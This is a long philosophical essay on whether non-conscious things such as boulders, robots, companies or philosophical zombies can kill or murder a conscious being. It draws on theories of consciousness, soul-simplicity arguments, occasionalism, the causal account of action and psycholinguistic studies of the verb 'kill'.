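# Whether something without consciousness can kill a conscious being

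## The question and the terms it turns on

Whether something without consciousness can kill a conscious being is a question in moral philosophy and in the philosophy of action, the study of what it is to do something rather than have it happen. It also arises in law, when a sleeping person or a company causes a death. Philosophers give conflicting answers, partly because they disagree about death, agency and blame, and partly because they use the same few words for different things.

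Take a single death. A woman goes to sleep in a wooden hut below a cliff, and in the morning her friends find her dead. Any of seven things could have caused it:

- A boulder worked loose and flattened the hut.
- A tiger got in.
- A stranger threw a man off the cliff, and he came through the roof and crushed her.
- Another guest struck her with a poker while sleepwalking.
- A company had sold the hut's owner a heater that its managers knew to leak carbon monoxide.
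- A security robot took her for an intruder and hit her.
- A philosophical zombie smothered her for her money. (A philosophical zombie is an imagined duplicate of a human being that behaves identically and has no experiences.)

Not all of the seven lack consciousness. The tiger presumably feels hunger, and the falling man certainly feels terror. They are included for comparison, because they separate features that usually occur together in a human killer. The falling man has a full mental life but does nothing. The company does a good deal, and if it feels nothing, its employees still do. The sleepwalker is an ordinary responsible adult by day, and it is hard to know what, if anything, he experienced that night. The robot has no experiences by stipulation, which leaves open whether any real machine has them.

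### Three questions in one

Whether something without consciousness can kill a conscious being can be a question about causes, namely whether the thing is able to end a conscious life. It can also be a question about action, namely whether what the thing does is an act of killing or only an event in which the conscious being dies. Finally, it can be a moral question about whether this is a wrongful killing for which someone or something deserves blame.

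Most people would readily say that a boulder can end a life, but philosophers disagree about whether it *does* anything in the sense in which a killer does something. Hardly anyone would blame it. In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly notes that hurricanes cause harm without any agency.

The moral question is harder for the robot. It can kill her as surely as the boulder can, but what it does looks more like an act, because it picks out a target and moves against it. If its engineers skipped a safety check that they knew it needed, her death is wrongful and they are to blame, whatever one thinks of the robot. If they took every reasonable care, then either the robot is to blame or nobody is, and if nobody is, it is unclear whether she suffered a wrong or only a disaster. So the moral question has two parts, whether the victim suffered a wrong and who is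 to blame for it, and a person can be sure about one but not the other.

### Consciousness, sentience and the zombie

The word "consciousness" has several meanings. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished two of them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), a paper that most later writers build on. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Information is access conscious if the mind can use it freely in reasoning and in the rational control of speech and action, whether or not anyone feels anything.

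Phenomenal and access consciousness usually occur together. *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, the shorter version of Block's paper, gives an example of each without the other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. On Block's description, she experienced the noise all along, but it became available for her to think about and act on only at noon. The second example is based on blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the first visual area of the brain. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance what is there when an experimenter presses them. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X on the left simply comes to him without any visual experience. That knowledge would be access conscious but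 not phenomenally conscious. No such patient seems to exist, and Block claims only that the case makes sense. From here on, "consciousness" on its own means the phenomenal kind.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness: it is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Seeing a square need not feel good or bad, so a creature could in principle have experiences without being sentient. The difference matters because some philosophers who argue that moral responsibility requires feeling mean the capacity for pleasure and pain, not experience in general. Véliz is one of them, and leaves open whether one capacity ever exists without the other.

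A zombie has all the access consciousness of a human being but no phenomenal consciousness. If it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. Philosophers have used zombies mainly to argue against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The argument's two premises are that zombies are conceivable and that whatever is conceivable is possible. If both are true, a world could be physically identical to ours and contain no experience, so experience must be something more than the physical. "Conceivable" here means that nobody can rule the thing out by reasoning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, few people if any think that zombies exist, many think them conceivable, and a growing number of sceptics doubt even that. Daniel Dennett, for one, held that people who claim to conceive of a zombie have not imagined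 it thoroughly enough.

Someone who sides with Dennett will say that the seventh case in the list describes nothing. But to test whether an unfeeling thing could murder, we only need something that reasons, talks and behaves as a human killer would, whatever it is made of. It doesn't have to match a human being atom for atom, as a zombie must to refute physicalism. Many physicalists accept that such a thing might lack experience. Functionalists disagree, because they hold that having a mind means having states with the right causes and effects, so anything that worked just as we do would feel as we do.

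### Killing, murder, harming and wronging

John Hyman, a philosopher of action, writes in *Three Fallacies about Action* that to kill something is to cause its death. "Cain killed Abel" leaves open whether Cain knew what he was doing, and whether he used a stone or a knife. "Cain murdered Abel" adds that he did it wickedly or unlawfully. A shark can therefore kill a swimmer but cannot murder one, except figuratively. Other philosophers think an act of any kind requires more than causation, and Hyman concedes that this has been the prevailing view in recent decades. A neutral definition of "killing" is bringing about a death, which leaves open whether a killer must also meet some further condition, such as having an intention.

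Legal definitions also separate killing from guilt. Under section 222 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a person commits homicide by causing the death of a human being, "directly or indirectly, by any means", and homicide may be culpable or not. Non-culpable homicide is not an offence. But only "a person" can commit homicide under this definition, so it excludes the boulder and the tiger before the question of fault arises.

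Murder also requires a particular state of mind. In Canada the standard case, in section 229 of the code as amended in 2019, is a killer who means to cause death, or who means to cause an injury that he knows is likely to be fatal and is reckless whether the victim dies. For England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on homicide lists among the elements of murder that the killer was sane, that the killing was unlawful, and that the killer intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. An English murderer therefore need not have known that death was likely. A guest who poisons the woman in the hut for an inheritance is a murderer under either rule. It is unclear whether the zombie could be one, because both definitions use words such as "means", "knows" and "intends", and philosophers disagree about whether a being that felt nothing could mean or know anything. Outside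 legal contexts, "murder" in this report means a wrongful killing by a responsible agent with the required state of mind.

To harm someone is to make things go worse for them. To wrong someone is to breach a duty that one has towards them in particular. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin, and so harm, the old baker without wronging him. A friend who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if nothing ever comes of it. Many writers add that wronging a person always violates one of her rights, but this is contested. Nico Cornell's book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025) collects examples of wrongs that violate no right, and of the reverse, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell. Defining wrongs as breaches of duty leaves that question open. Under this definition, the hut case raises the same puzzle as the robot, because the boulder harms the woman about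 as badly as anything could, but it is not obvious that a boulder has duties to breach.

### Agents and patients

In the broadest sense, an agent is whatever brings about a change, and a patient is whatever undergoes it. In Hyman's example, Paul melts butter in a pan, so Paul is the agent and the butter is the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers more often use "agency" only for intentional action, so the boulder is not an agent in that sense.

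The moral versions of the two words have different meanings. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines such a being as one that others can wrong. Burning a cat wrongs the cat, whereas slashing a painting wrongs its owner or the public rather than the canvas.

"Moral agent" is harder to define. Vinit Haksar's Routledge Encyclopedia entry, *Moral agents* (1998), says that moral agents are accountable for some of their conduct, have duties, and are therefore open to praise and blame. Jen Semler points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that these features may not always occur together. A twelve-year-old, for example, has duties to his little sister, though it would be unfair to blame him as one would an adult. Writers on machines use the term more broadly. James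 Moor's widely used scale, which Véliz sets out, starts with "ethical impact agents", whose actions merely have ethical consequences. The second level is things that people have designed with ethics in mind, such as cash machines. The third is agents that can identify ethical problems and work out answers, and the top level is agents that can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The security robot meets the lowest standard because hitting someone has ethical consequences, but it cannot meet the highest because it has no consciousness.

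The standards at either end of the scale leave little to argue about, so it is better to use Semler's, which is demanding but does not settle the matter in advance. On this standard, a moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers do not meet this standard because, Semler says, they act but do not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness.

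A toddler or an infant is nevertheless a moral patient, and Tom Regan built much of his defence of animals on that combination. Infants and animals may bring about suffering or even death, Regan (1983) writes in *The Case for Animal Rights*, and other people may have to stop them by force, yet they have done nothing wrong, because they cannot weigh what they do against any principle. A two-year-old who finds a loaded gun can kill and cannot murder. To beat the same child would be to wrong her. (Regan keeps the phrase "moral patient" for beings of this kind, who are not agents. In the wider and now more common use, the woman in the hut is both.)

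Haksar thinks a moral agent must also be a moral patient, unless one uses "moral agent" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. The traditional view likewise makes agents a subset of patients. This is plainly right for human beings, since every adult who can answer for her conduct can also suffer, but the zombie is a harder case. Many philosophers hold that only a being with interests can be a patient. A Cambridge University Press text on moral status gives this as the reason paintings and cars are not patients. If interests require feeling, and a thing that feels nothing could still act for moral reasons, then the zombie would have a duty not to kill the woman, though nobody would owe it anything. Semler raises this as a possible consequence of her argument. A critic could deny that the zombie is an agent, or allow that a being might have interests without feelings.

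### Where the main views part

Some people answer no even to the question about causes, because they hold that a mindless thing cannot destroy a mind, however badly it damages the body. Everyone else accepts that the boulder can end the woman's life.

Those who grant this disagree about what can act. For Hyman, the boulder, the tiger and the robot all kill the victim in the same sense as the poisoner does, because each causes her death. *Action and Agent* (1965) states and then examines the opposing view that material objects do not do anything. On this view, things happen to them and around them, and only human beings and perhaps some animals act.

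Véliz and Semler could agree completely about the boulder and still disagree about blame, because they differ on whether a moral agent must be able to feel. Véliz holds that it must, so the zombie is no more a murderer than the tiger is. Semler argues that a being with no experiences could have every capacity that moral agency requires, in which case the zombie may be as guilty as the poisoner.

Other philosophers start from the victim. Frederike Kaldewaij argues that death harms humans and conscious animals because it deprives them of the goods that continued life would have brought, and that loss is the same size whatever caused it. This view doesn't settle whether the woman under the boulder was wronged or only unlucky. If a wrong requires a wrongdoer, nobody wronged her, though her death still harmed her.

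## The view that a mindless thing cannot destroy a mind

Everyone agrees that the woman's body is crushed under the boulder. Some philosophers have denied that the boulder destroys *her*, because they think a conscious subject is not the kind of thing that can be broken. Others have denied that the boulder does anything, because they think only a being with a will can cause anything. A person could hold either view without the other.

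### The soul that cannot come apart

The classic argument for an unbreakable soul is in Plato's *Phaedo*, quoted here from Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation. On the day of his execution, Socrates teases his friends for fearing that the soul blows away at death, especially if a man happens to die in a high wind. He then asks what sort of thing can scatter in the first place, and argues roughly as follows:

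1. Things made of parts are liable to come apart, and things without parts are not.
2. Things that never change most probably have no parts, and things that keep changing probably do.
3. The unchanging things, such as equality itself and beauty itself, are invisible, and only reason can grasp them. The changing things, such as horses and cloaks, are visible.
4. The soul is invisible. It is steadiest when it thinks about unchanging things on its own, and by nature it rules the body, as the divine rules the mortal.
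5. So the soul resembles the things without parts, and we should expect it to be entirely indissoluble, "or nearly so".

The last step relies on resemblance, which is weak support. Socrates' friend Simmias objects that the harmony of a well-tuned lyre is also invisible, beautiful and rather divine, while the wood and strings are physical. Yet if someone smashes the lyre, the harmony is gone immediately, while the wood lasts for years. If the soul is a kind of harmony among the elements of the body, it should likewise perish first. Socrates answers later in the dialogue that a harmony cannot exist before its lyre, whereas the friends have already agreed that the soul exists before birth, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that it does.

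Another gap, as the University of Notre Dame's *Platonic arguments for the immortality of the soul* points out, is that Socrates seems to assume a thing can be destroyed only by coming apart. Perhaps a thing without parts could vanish.

Moses Mendelssohn, in *Phaedon; Or, The Death of Socrates* (1767), tried to close both gaps by rewriting the dialogue with Socrates as an eighteenth-century philosopher. His argument that the soul has no parts is much better than Plato's. Mendelssohn argues that to compare two things, a single subject must have both in mind. If one part of me heard the first note of a tune and another part heard the second, nothing in me would hear the interval. Something would have to combine what the parts held, and if that thing had parts too, the same problem would arise again. If instead every part held the whole thought, there would be many thinkers rather than one.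 He concludes that whatever thinks must be simple, meaning that it has no parts.

Mendelssohn argues that a simple thing, such as the soul, cannot vanish naturally, either suddenly or by degrees. Nature always passes from one state to its opposite through something in between, as day passes into night through dusk, but there is nothing between existing and not existing. Even if a soul weakened along with a sick body until it had only a few dim ideas left, the final step would still be a leap from existence to nothing. He grants that God could annihilate a soul by a miracle, but holds that a good God would not. If he is right, neither a boulder nor anything else in nature can end a soul.

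### Whether a simple thing could fade away

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, replied that a thing without parts has no size to lose but can still have a degree of strength. A musical note can get quieter without losing any part. Consciousness also comes in degrees, Kant says, with infinitely many between full alertness and none. So a simple soul could lose its powers gradually until nothing remained. He called this "elanguescence".

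It's debatable whether this answers Mendelssohn, who had considered fading and thought the last step was still a leap. Simon and Marshall set out his reasoning in *Mendelssohn, Kant, and the Mereotopology of Immortality* (2017). To stop existing, a simple thing would need a last moment at which it exists, immediately followed by a first moment at which it doesn't. But time is continuous, so there is always a third moment between any two, and the thing can never stop existing.

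The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that a thing that stops existing doesn't need both a last moment of existence and a first moment of non-existence. Suppose the soul exists at every instant up to and including noon, and at no instant afterwards. Then noon is its last moment of existence, and it has no first moment of non-existence, just as there is no smallest number greater than twelve. This seems right as a point about continuous time. Simon and Marshall think Mendelssohn could still reply that the soul must either exist at noon or not, yet nothing seems to explain why it does one rather than the other. Mendelssohn believed that no fact is wholly arbitrary, so he could conclude that the soul never stops existing. Simon and Marshall find no obvious flaw in this argument.

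But the argument needs a strong premise, that every fact about a boundary has an explanation, and most people would sooner accept one unexplained fact about one instant than an everlasting soul. The argument also doesn't show that the soul is simple, and Kant's more basic objection is to that assumption. He says the "I" in "I think" is always single, but this is a fact about the form of our thoughts, and it doesn't follow that the thing doing the thinking is a simple substance. He adds in a note that, for all we can tell by reasoning, a simple substance might split into two by dividing its degree of power, or several might fuse into one. He doesn't believe this happens, but uses these examples to show how little the word "simple" rules out.

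Kant also rejects materialism. He argues that it can't explain the thinking subject, because nothing real in space is simple, and that we can't know whether the soul can exist apart from the body.

For the woman in the hut, the survival of a substance may not matter. Kirill Chepurin, in *Kant on the Soul's Intensity*, notes that Kant's reply shifts attention from the soul's substance to its powers. That may be unfair to Mendelssohn, but we were asking about the woman's powers. Cebes, one of Mendelssohn's own characters, asks what we would gain if the soul outlived the body in a permanent swoon, with no knowledge of itself and no memory. Mendelssohn's Socrates concedes that sleep and fainting can remove all consciousness for a time. To rule out an endless faint, he has to appeal to God's purposes, arguing that God would not let minds develop such perfections only to waste them.

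So even if the argument from simplicity were sound, it would show only that the soul continues to exist, perhaps without ever feeling anything again. If the boulder left the woman's soul permanently unconscious, there would no longer be a conscious being there, and it would be strange to say that she had survived as one.

### Neither slayer nor slain

The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture set on a battlefield, uses a different argument to reach a more radical conclusion. The warrior Arjuna does not want to fight his own relatives, and the god Krishna tells him that his reluctance is based on a mistake. In the translation in Vedabase's *Chapter Two*, Krishna says in verse 19 that "the self slays not nor is slain", and adds in verse 20 that the self is never born, never dies, and does not perish with the body.

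In Chinmayananda and Sankara's *Srimad Bhagavad Gita Chapter 2*, the philosopher Sankara explains the verse by saying that the self never changes and so can neither act nor be acted on. It therefore cannot kill or be killed. On this reading, Arjuna is wrong to believe that he will kill Bhishma, an elder on the other side, and so is anyone who believes that he dies when his body does.

Unlike Plato's soul, the self that Sankara describes cannot do anything. The Gita gives no special support to the idea that mindless things can't destroy minds, though it is tempting to quote it for that purpose. If Sankara is right, a poisoner with a rich inner life can no more destroy the woman's self than the boulder can.

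Other commentators' readings are more compatible with the ordinary idea of killing. Madhvacharya, in *Bhagavad Gita*, takes the verse to mean that the self acts only when God's power energises it. Prabhupada, in *Bhagavad Gita 2.19*, says that weapons kill only the body, and adds that this does not encourage killing bodies. So someone who believes the self is indestructible can still say that the boulder killed the woman, meaning that it ended her bodily life.

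In the Gita the body really does die. Pakudha Kaccayana, a teacher in ancient India, denied even that. His doctrine appears in *The Fruits of the Contemplative Life*, an early Buddhist discourse that is hostile to him and may omit some of his reasoning. According to the discourse, he taught that there are seven substances: earth, liquid, fire, wind, pleasure, pain and the soul. They are uncreated and unchanging, and none can affect another. So there is no killer, and even a man who cuts off someone's head takes no life, because the sword only passes between the substances.

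King Ajatasattu reports this teaching to the Buddha. He had good reason to find it comforting, because he had arranged his own father's death, but he says that he left dissatisfied.

If nothing can affect the soul, then nothing can hurt it, and Pakudha accepts that the substances cannot cause one another pleasure or pain. But then a woman whom a sword cannot harm should not be able to get a toothache either. The permanence of the substances also does little to show that a person cannot be destroyed, since a house can be demolished while its bricks survive. In the same discourse, another teacher, Ajita Kesakambalin, also starts from lasting elements but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says that a person is a composite of earth, liquid, fire and wind, and is annihilated when the composite breaks up.

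### Whether bodies cause anything

The other way to argue that a boulder cannot kill is to deny that it has any causal power. The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche did so in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75). He held that a true cause must have a necessary connection with its effect. We can conceive without contradiction of a boulder landing on a sleeper who then gets up unharmed, so the boulder is not a true cause. Only God's will has a necessary connection with its effects, because God is all-powerful. The boulder's fall is just the occasion on which God brings about the death, which is why the view is called occasionalism.

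George Berkeley argues differently. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he holds that bodies are collections of ideas, which exist only in being perceived. An idea therefore contains nothing beyond what we perceive in it. When we examine our ideas, Berkeley says, we find colours, shapes and motions but never any power or activity, so ideas, and the bodies made of them, do nothing. Something must still cause ideas to come and go. Other ideas can't, and Berkeley thinks he has already shown that matter doesn't exist, so the cause must be a spirit. We know that a spirit can act because we can call up and dismiss images at will, whereas to talk of "unthinking agents" is to "amuse ourselves with words". We don't choose what we see when we open our eyes, so a greater spirit must produce it.

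On Berkeley's view, God produces the falling boulder and then the death in the hut, in a regular order that we call a law of nature. Concluding that the boulder caused the death would be the same error as concluding that the sun causes heat, one of Berkeley's examples.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid rejected Berkeley's theory of matter but agreed with him about power. Reid argued in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that the power to do something implies the power not to do it, and that only a being with will and understanding can decide whether to do it. A boulder can't stop itself from falling, so in Reid's strict sense it has no active power. He allowed that scientists use the word "cause" more loosely, for whatever a law of nature connects with an effect.

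The obvious objection is that poison kills people. At the start of Mendelssohn's dialogue, the people of a distant town have heard only that Socrates drank poison and died, and they take it for granted that the poison killed him. Berkeley expected this objection. He agreed that people would laugh at anyone who refused to say that fire heats, and advised us to "think with the learned, and speak with the vulgar". His view doesn't make medicine pointless, because we can still learn from the laws of nature what follows drinking hemlock and what might prevent it.

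This defence works, but it makes Berkeley's denial barely relevant to the case of the hut. He can accept that deaths regularly follow when boulders land on sleepers, and that the woman would have lived if she had slept elsewhere. That is about all most people mean when they say the boulder killed her, and Reid's looser sense of "cause" covers it too.

In the strict sense, a murderer doesn't kill anyone either. Between the poisoner stirring the cup and the victim's heart stopping, there are only bodies acting on bodies. If bodies cause nothing, the poisoner causes only the stirring, and God causes the death. Malebranche would say that God causes the stirring too. So the doctrine can't show that minds kill and boulders don't.

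The poisoner still differs from the boulder in having willed the death. Berkeley makes a similar point in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), where he has to explain why his theory doesn't make God guilty of every murder. He argues that guilt lies in the will and not in the outward movement, since a soldier or an executioner may make the same movements as a murderer. That is a sensible view of blame, and someone who thinks boulders can cause deaths can accept all of it. Whether a thing without a will can count as an agent is a separate question, which modern philosophers of action debate without appealing to God.

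### What injury and anaesthesia do to a mind

The best evidence that mindless things can end a mind is how easily they affect it. Lucretius, the Roman poet who defended Epicurus's theory that everything consists of atoms and empty space, collected examples in Book III of *On the Nature of Things*. The mind grows up with the body and declines with it in old age. Wine muddles it, epilepsy throws it into confusion, and medicine can restore it. Lucretius concluded that something so dependent on the body must die with it. Mendelssohn's version of Simmias also remarks that every sickness of the body weakens or disorders the soul in some way.

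Modern medicine has made the case against this view much stronger. An anaesthetist can make a patient unconscious in about a minute with a few millilitres of propofol, a drug that has no mind. Lack of oxygen or a fairly small injury to the upper brainstem can also end consciousness, sometimes permanently. Brain damage can also remove only part of consciousness, as in blindsight, where a person loses some conscious vision but the rest of their mind stays much as it was.

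A believer in a separate soul may answer that the brain is only the soul's instrument, and that destroying it no more kills the soul than destroying a piano kills the pianist. But a pianist without a piano still knows that she wants to play, whereas patients usually wake from a general anaesthetic with nothing to report. This doesn't prove that they experienced nothing, because anaesthetics also block memory, and some patients who respond to commands during an operation remember nothing afterwards. The effects of damage to part of the brain are harder for the believer to explain. If losing a small part of the brain takes away part of what a person can experience, it would be surprising if losing the whole brain restored all of it.

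This evidence shows only that mindless things can suspend or reduce consciousness. The claim that they can end it permanently is an inference, because nobody can observe the permanent end of their own consciousness. The inference is still strong, and the argument from simplicity gives little reason to resist it.

### What a dualist can still hold

Dualists believe that the mind, or at least experience, is something beyond the physical, but they can still accept that boulders kill people. Even if the zombie argument works, it does not show that experience could continue without a brain. Many dualists now think that laws of nature tie experience to brain activity, in which case experience stops when the activity does.

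Some still argue for a soul in the older sense. Simon and Marshall mention Peter Unger, who starts from the fact that a body or brain has no sharp boundary. Adding or removing an atom at the edge gives a slightly different lump of matter, equally suited to do the thinking. There are countless such lumps where the woman is lying, yet there seems to be only one of her, so perhaps she is none of them. This is a serious argument that the thinker is not physical. But a non-physical thing need not be permanent, and a soul that depended on a working brain would be as vulnerable as the brain.

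Most dualists also accept that bodies affect minds, since a pin in the finger causes pain. So they can't object in general to a mindless thing acting on a mind. They would need a specific reason why it could cause pain but never end all feeling. The reasons offered are the mind's simplicity, which does not protect consciousness, and the goodness of God, which is a matter of faith or theology.

A dualist who does have that faith can hold that the woman is still conscious somewhere after the boulder falls. But her life in the hut is over, and her friends can say, without contradicting the dualist, that the boulder killed her.

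## The view that anything that causes a death can kill

If a boulder can end the woman's life, the simplest description is that the boulder kills her. This is the causal account, on which to kill is to cause a death. It implies that storms, poisons and machines kill in the same sense as poisoners do, and that what the killer felt or intended is a separate question.

### Action as causing a change

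The causal account of killing follows from a general theory of action. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) define an action as an agent's causing of an event, and an agent as anything that makes things happen. When a poisoner kills a woman, the event is her death, which they call the result of the action because there would be no killing without it. Her friends' grief is only a consequence, since the poisoner would have killed her even if nobody had grieved.

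The definition doesn't require an agent to have a mind. Oxygen rusts iron and acid dissolves zinc, so both are agents under it. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc, much as Reid had said that real power includes the power to hold back. Alvarez and Hyman reply that although the acid can't choose whether to use its power, it still has that power, and using it is enough for agency.

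Taylor also thought that lifeless things are only ever acted upon. But a boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one, and the boulder likewise is acted upon when the rain loosens it and acts when it flattens the hut. Alvarez and Hyman add that it is more tempting to think of sticks and stones as passive than to think of radium or a volcano that way.

John Locke argued that when one ball hits another, it only passes motion on, since it loses as much as the other gains. He thought we get the idea of *producing* motion from moving our own limbs at will. Hyman answers that energy is also conserved when people move. If producing a change meant adding to the world's total energy, nobody could act without a miracle, and a poisoner would be no more an agent than a boulder. This seems right, and it leaves little reason to think that only human beings start anything.

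Hyman also argues that if killing required an intention, "kill" would need one meaning for soldiers and another for floods. He finds no such double meaning in verbs like "grind", which applies in the same sense to a cook with meat and to a bird's gizzard with seeds. "Kill" seems to work the same way, since we can say that the winter killed more of the army than the enemy did without sounding as if we're making a pun. We usually assume that a human killer knew what he was doing, but that needn't be part of what "kill" means. We also assume that the Pope was clothed when we hear that he walked across St Peter's Square, though being clothed isn't part of what "walk" means.

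### What can kill and what can murder

The linguists Ausensi, Yu and Smith point out in *Agent entailments and the division of labor between functional structure and roots* that floods, cancer and weapons can kill people, but it makes no literal sense to say that cancer murdered every man in a hospital. The same restriction applies to "assassinate", "slay" and "massacre".

Adverbs give the same result. John can kill Tom by accident, but he can't murder Tom by accident unless he meant to murder somebody else. "Killed on purpose" is informative, while "murdered on purpose" sounds redundant. So intention is part of the meaning of "murder" but not of "kill", though we tend to assume it when the subject of "kill" is human.

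In one test, a knight accidentally kills his king at sword practice, a wizard revives the king, and the knight then stabs him deliberately. Ausensi and colleagues accept "The knight killed the king again" but reject "The knight assassinated the king again", because the accident counts as a first killing but not as a first assassination.

These judgements are the intuitions of two of the authors. Two reviewers disagreed with them about other "again" sentences, in which the second killer is a different person, but the basic contrast doesn't depend on those sentences, and few English speakers would dispute it.

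Hyman's definition of murder requires wickedness or unlawfulness as well as intention, because a soldier who shoots an enemy in battle intends to kill him but is not necessarily a murderer.

Even if "kill" doesn't require a mind, it may require more than causing a death. In *Re-Examining Instrumental Subjects from an Empirical Stance*, Grimm and de Marneffe collected 100 written, non-metaphorical uses of "kill" with instrument-like subjects from the British National Corpus. The subjects included diseases, poisons and weapons. They conclude that the verb needs a subject with some "internal power", whether or not that subject is alive. This fits a disease well, but a knife has little power until somebody picks it up. Because they selected only sentences with such subjects, their sample can't be used to estimate how common these uses are.

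### Killing and causing to die

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1970 that "kill" does not mean "cause to die". Kanazawa's *Simplex Causatives and Sub-lexical Scope* gives the standard pair of example sentences. We can say that John caused Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but not that John killed Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. If the two expressions meant the same thing, we should be able to swap them.

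Killing requires more than causing a death, but the evidence is against a mind being the extra requirement. In another of Kanazawa's examples, a falling roof tile hits John outside his house in north London, and he dies in a hospital in central London. We can say that the tile killed him in London, but not that it killed him in the hospital. The same restriction applies to the tile and to the man with the knife, so it can't come from having a mind.

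Alvarez and Hyman have a better explanation. If a queen poisons a king on Tuesday in one Danish town and he dies on Thursday in another, she killed him that week, in Denmark. A killing is the causing of a death, so its date and place have to be broad enough to cover both the poisoning and the death. "Killed" is a single verb and takes only one date, whereas "caused to die" has two verbs and can take a date for each.

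A killing can also involve a delay between the cause and the death. In *Transitives with inchoative semantics*, Martin, Schäfer and Pinon (2024) imagine that Godzilla pushes someone out of a window on Sunday and she dies on Tuesday night. Godzilla killed her, even though it sounds wrong to say that he killed her on Tuesday night. Yet they find it acceptable to say that *the fall* eventually killed her on Tuesday night. So "kill" is easier to use with the date of a later death when its subject is an event, which certainly has no mind.

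"Kill" does seem to add the idea of directness. Kanazawa uses an example from the psychologist Phillip Wolff, in which Sara opens a window and a breeze comes in and blows a door open. Sara caused the door to open, but we wouldn't normally say that she opened it. Wolff notes that "opened" sounds better if she was using the breeze on purpose, and Kanazawa found signs of a similar effect in a survey of only 11 English speakers. So an intention can make it more natural to say that someone did something through a long chain of causes. A boulder that lands on a sleeper causes the death directly, so it doesn't need an intention to count as killing.

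Hyman would concede less. He borrows a point from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a remark can be odd or misleading and still be true. If a man has finished his dinner, we wouldn't say that he has begun it, but he has. Similarly, describing a direct stabbing as "causing to die" may be odd without being false. This accounts for the oddness of the longer phrase, but it does less to explain why "kill" sounds wrong when the chain of causes is long. There Hyman has to say that we are using the word more strictly than its meaning requires.

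### How readers handle mindless subjects

Researchers can also test whether such verbs imply a mind by timing how long people take to read them. The linguist James Pustejovsky proposed that "The gun killed Mary" is shorthand, in which "the gun" stands for somebody's act of shooting it. If so, readers should need slightly longer to understand the sentence.

Lowder and Gordon (2012), in *The pistol that injured the cowboy*, tracked the eyes of 24 students as they read 30 sentences. One began "The sheriff that the cowboy injured" in one version and "The sheriff that the pistol injured" in another. The time from a reader's first look at the verb until the eyes moved past it, including any glances back, averaged 518 milliseconds when the verb's subject was a person and 633 when it was a thing.

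A second experiment, with 32 students and 40 sentences, compared simple sentences such as "The cowboy concealed the pistol" and "The pistol injured the cowboy". The time at the verb was 379 milliseconds for the first type and 415 for the second. The difference disappeared when the verb was in a relative clause, as in "the pistol that injured the cowboy". This comparison is less well controlled because the two sentences contain different verbs.

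So far these results fit Pustejovsky's view. But the "things" in the first experiment included an avalanche, a pizza and a church as well as weapons, and Lowder and Gordon say this mixture makes it hard to identify what caused the difficulty. People can also read a sentence slowly without thinking it false. When fifteen other people rated how likely the described events were, the versions with people and the versions with things both averaged 3.2 out of 5.

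Lowder and Gordon (2015), in *Natural forces as agents*, then tested natural forces and instruments separately. Fifty-two students read 32 sentences such as "The tornado injured the farmer" or "The revolver injured the farmer". They spent 64 milliseconds less at the verb after a natural force (349) than after an instrument (413). In relative clauses the difference shrank to 28 milliseconds. Lowder and Gordon conclude that readers treat a natural force much as they treat a living agent, because it can start something by itself.

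If the verb required a mind, the tornado should have been as awkward a subject as the revolver. The result is only indirect evidence about killing. The 2015 experiment included no sentences with human or animal subjects, so the likeness between tornadoes and living agents rests on a comparison with the earlier work. The example verb is "injured", and extending the result to "killed" is an inference, though a natural one. Pustejovsky's proposal may well be right about guns, but it can't fully explain sentences about floods and boulders, since there is usually nobody for them to stand for.

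### Davidson's test

The main rival to the causal account is Donald Davidson's view that an event is someone's action only if what the person does is intentional under some description. Hyman holds Davidson especially responsible for the orthodox view that only human beings really act.

Suppose a nurse means to give a patient a sedative, picks up the wrong vial, and kills him. What she did was intentional under the description "giving an injection" but not under the description "killing the patient". Davidson holds that these describe the same action. Because it was intentional under one of them, the killing was something she did, although she never intended it. By contrast, the man who falls through the roof of the hut does nothing on the way down that is intentional under any description, so crushing the woman is not his action.

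Davidson agrees with the causal account that a person who kills causes a death. In a passage Alvarez and Hyman quote, he calls the claim that someone killed a victim "an elliptical way of saying" that some act of the killer's, such as putting poison in a grapefruit, caused the death. But he thinks the cause must be an event, and that the event is an act only if it passes his test. Alvarez and Hyman think the cause is the agent itself, which can be an inanimate thing such as a tile.

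The test usefully separates what we do from what merely happens to us or through us, which is a large part of what people want from a theory of action. It counts blunders as actions, but not tics. It also avoids relying on a special relation between agents and events. Davidson thought we understand such a relation only when we can restate it as one event causing another.

Davidson's account has more trouble with sleep. Hyman observes that if he pulls a blanket across himself while asleep, he has acted, though not voluntarily. Davidson must either deny this or say that the sleeper had an intention, and he would face the same choice over the sleepwalker with the poker. Someone who finds it obvious that the sleepwalker struck the woman will prefer the causal account here.

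### A truck on a hill

The two accounts are easiest to compare when there is no killer in the ordinary sense. A driver parks a truck on a slope on Monday and forgets to set the handbrake. On Thursday, the truck rolls downhill with nobody inside and kills a walker.

On the causal account, the truck killed the walker. It was a heavy moving object, and it crushed him. It is less clear whether the driver also killed him. Alvarez and Hyman do not count a failure to act as an action. They think we may be willing to say that someone caused a death by neglecting a duty of care, but that it is also plausible to say the person only let it happen.

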